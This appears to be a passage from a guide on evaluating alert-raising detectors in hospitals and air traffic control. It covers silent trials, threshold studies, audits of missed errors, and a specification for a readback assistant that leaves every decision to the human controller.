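In a silent trial, the detector runs on live cases, but the staff handling them do not see its output. Reviewers later compare its alarms with what happened. The comparison gives the predictive value at the real base rate and shows how many alarms staff would have received. It also shows how many of the errors staff caught without its help, so designers can estimate what the detector would add.

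The trial has to take place where the detector will be used. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of an In-Hospital Optimized Early Warning Score* (2020) reports that many off-the-shelf scores for patient deterioration perform poorly in a given hospital.

Predictive value is also easier to measure before people start responding to alerts. Suppose an alert leads a nurse to give a patient fluids, and the patient recovers. In the records, this looks the same as a false alarm, because the predicted emergency never happened. Predictive value will therefore appear worse as the programme prevents more emergencies. A silent trial avoids this problem, but the organisation has to decide beforehand what reviewers should do if they discover someone in danger.

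#### When the detector is good, poor and wrong

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the detector, so the next step is to test people and the detector together. An average over typical cases can hide serious harm from misleading predictions, like the harm in the nurse study. Testers should therefore measure how well people perform alone, and then with the detector when it performs well, when it performs poorly, and when it is plainly wrong.

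Testers need to weight the results by how often each situation occurs. Suppose a detector raises people's accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 40 when it is wrong. If the detector is right in 90% of cases, average accuracy rises by 9 points from those cases and falls by 4 from the rest, a net gain of 5. If it is right in 80%, the gain and the loss are both 8 points and cancel out. Testers would also want to know whether the cases it gets wrong are especially dangerous.

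#### Testing at the threshold

Once the alarms go live, researchers can estimate their effect by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are almost equally sick, but only the first triggers alerts, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method, called regression discontinuity, with 963 patients at one hospital. Alerts reduced the risk of an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

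This comparison is well suited to choosing a threshold because it measures the value of the weakest alarms. If patients just above the threshold do no better than those just below, the hospital could probably raise the threshold without losing much. A drawback of the study is that escalations included calls to the rapid-response team, which depend on staff decisions as well as on how sick the patient is.

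A randomised trial provides stronger evidence when an organisation can manage one. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of a warning system that analyses nurses' notes, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. Results elsewhere are less consistent. Of the 12 studies reviewed in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* that measured mortality, five found better survival and seven found no significant change.

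### Counting the misses

A detector's predictive value can drift once it is in use, as the work, the staff or the software changes. Reviewers can track it by checking a sample of each type of alarm every month. They should check overrides the same way, because a rising override rate could mean that the alarms are getting worse or that people have stopped looking at them.

Misses are harder to count because nothing draws attention to them. Kaiser can count them because hospitals record every death and every transfer to intensive care, whether or not there was an alert. With readbacks, an error that neither the controller nor the software noticed goes uncounted unless it causes an incident. A workplace that counts only reported misses will therefore overestimate its detector. The detector will even appear to improve if people become less watchful, because they will report fewer misses.

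The remedy is to audit a random sample of the cases the detector did not flag. The Icelandic readback results show how large that sample has to be. If reviewers listened to 300 unflagged exchanges and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged exchanges contained one. But 1% of the 1,984 unflagged exchanges in Iceland would be about 20 missed errors, compared with 71 that the detector caught, so its detection rate could still be as low as 78%. To show that the rate was above 95%, reviewers would need to hear about 1,600 unflagged exchanges without finding an error.

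Reviewers looking for missed errors can save effort by sampling more heavily from exchanges that scored just below the alarm threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated. They then have to weight the results to represent all the exchanges that raised no alarm. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because software that misrecognizes a number may give an incorrect readback a very low score.

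Reviewers miss errors too. If two of them listen to the same recordings separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 15 are the same. The second reviewer found 15 of the first one's 20, or 75%, so the second reviewer's 18 errors are probably about 75% of the total. That puts the total at about 24. Together the reviewers found 23, so they both missed about one. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to hear.

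### A specification for a readback assistant

The following specification applies these rules to software that checks pilots' readbacks for air traffic controllers. Its numbers are starting points and should be revised after a silent trial.

#### What it shows and when it interrupts

| Situation | What the controller gets | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of an error, or an error with minor consequences | Nothing, but the system records it | |
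| Moderate evidence of a wrong flight level, heading, runway or aircraft, or of a missing readback of one of these | A silent mark beside the aircraft on the radar screen | After 30 seconds, or when someone corrects the error |
| Strong evidence of one of these errors, still uncorrected after a few seconds | The same mark with a short sound | When the controller dismisses it or someone corrects the error |

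The mark shows the instruction and the readback side by side, for example "110" and "130". A button replays the pilot's transmission, so the controller can judge the evidence without relying on the software's conclusion. The assistant displays no percentage. It also never marks a readback as correct, because that would encourage controllers to stop listening.

The assistant waits a few seconds so that the controller or pilot can correct the error first, but it skips the wait if another aircraft is close enough for the error to cause an immediate conflict. It never speaks to the pilot or changes an instruction, because the controller can repeat the instruction in a few seconds and a wrong automatic message could cause the confusion it was meant to prevent.

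The assistant should make an average of no more than two sounds per controller per hour, and at least half of them should concern a serious error that nobody had corrected. The HAAWAII detector would not have met that standard. Even if the wait had removed every alarm about an error that someone corrected, 161 of its 216 alarms would have remained, and only about 16 of those would have been useful. At most, it would have been suitable for the silent marks. A controller who handled 120 exchanges an hour would have seen about nine marks an hour before the assistant left out minor errors. A newer detector could be allowed to trigger sounds if it did better in the silent trial.

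#### Who decides

The controller in charge of the aircraft decides whether to repeat an instruction and doesn't have to give a reason for dismissing a mark. A supervisor can put the assistant into silent mode with one switch. Staff test the switch every month from each workstation.

A board that includes working controllers, safety staff and a pilots' representative sets the thresholds and the list of serious errors, and the supplier can't change them. After any software update that affects detection, the assistant returns to silent mode until it has passed another trial.

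A controller needs time to check before having the final say, and this is the hardest of the conditions to meet here. If the controller is too busy to replay a transmission, asking the pilot to confirm the instruction is usually the safest response.

#### What it logs

For every exchange, the system keeps:

- the recording, the text and the values that the software extracted
- the score, the software version and the threshold at the time
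- whether it showed a mark, made a sound or suppressed one, and why
- what the controller did, and whether and when anyone corrected the error

Only the safety team can link these records to a named controller, and managers can't use dismissed alerts to discipline anyone. Controllers therefore have no reason to act on every alert just to protect themselves.

Each month, two reviewers separately listen to a random sample of exchanges, including some where the assistant stayed silent. Each controller also works one shift a month with the assistant in silent mode, so the safety team can see whether controllers are getting worse at catching errors by themselves.

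#### What would withdraw it

The assistant returns to silent mode if fewer than 40 of the last 100 sounds were useful, if sounds exceed the budget for a month, or if the switch fails a test. It can leave silent mode once the team has fixed the problem and repeated the trial.

Permanent withdrawal depends on a different measure, the share of serious errors that someone corrects in time. The silent trial provides the baseline. In Iceland, people corrected 78% of all readback errors without the assistant. If the audits don't show a higher share of serious errors corrected after a year with the assistant, the air navigation service removes it, however accurate the software is.

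The service has to plan audits large enough to inform this decision. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 78% to 90%, reviewers would need about 140 serious errors from the silent trial and another 140 from the period with the assistant. If serious errors occurred in 1% of exchanges, they would have to listen to about 14,000 exchanges in each period. Even then, the service would have a one in five chance of removing an assistant that had brought about that improvement. Listening to more recordings before deciding would reduce that risk.
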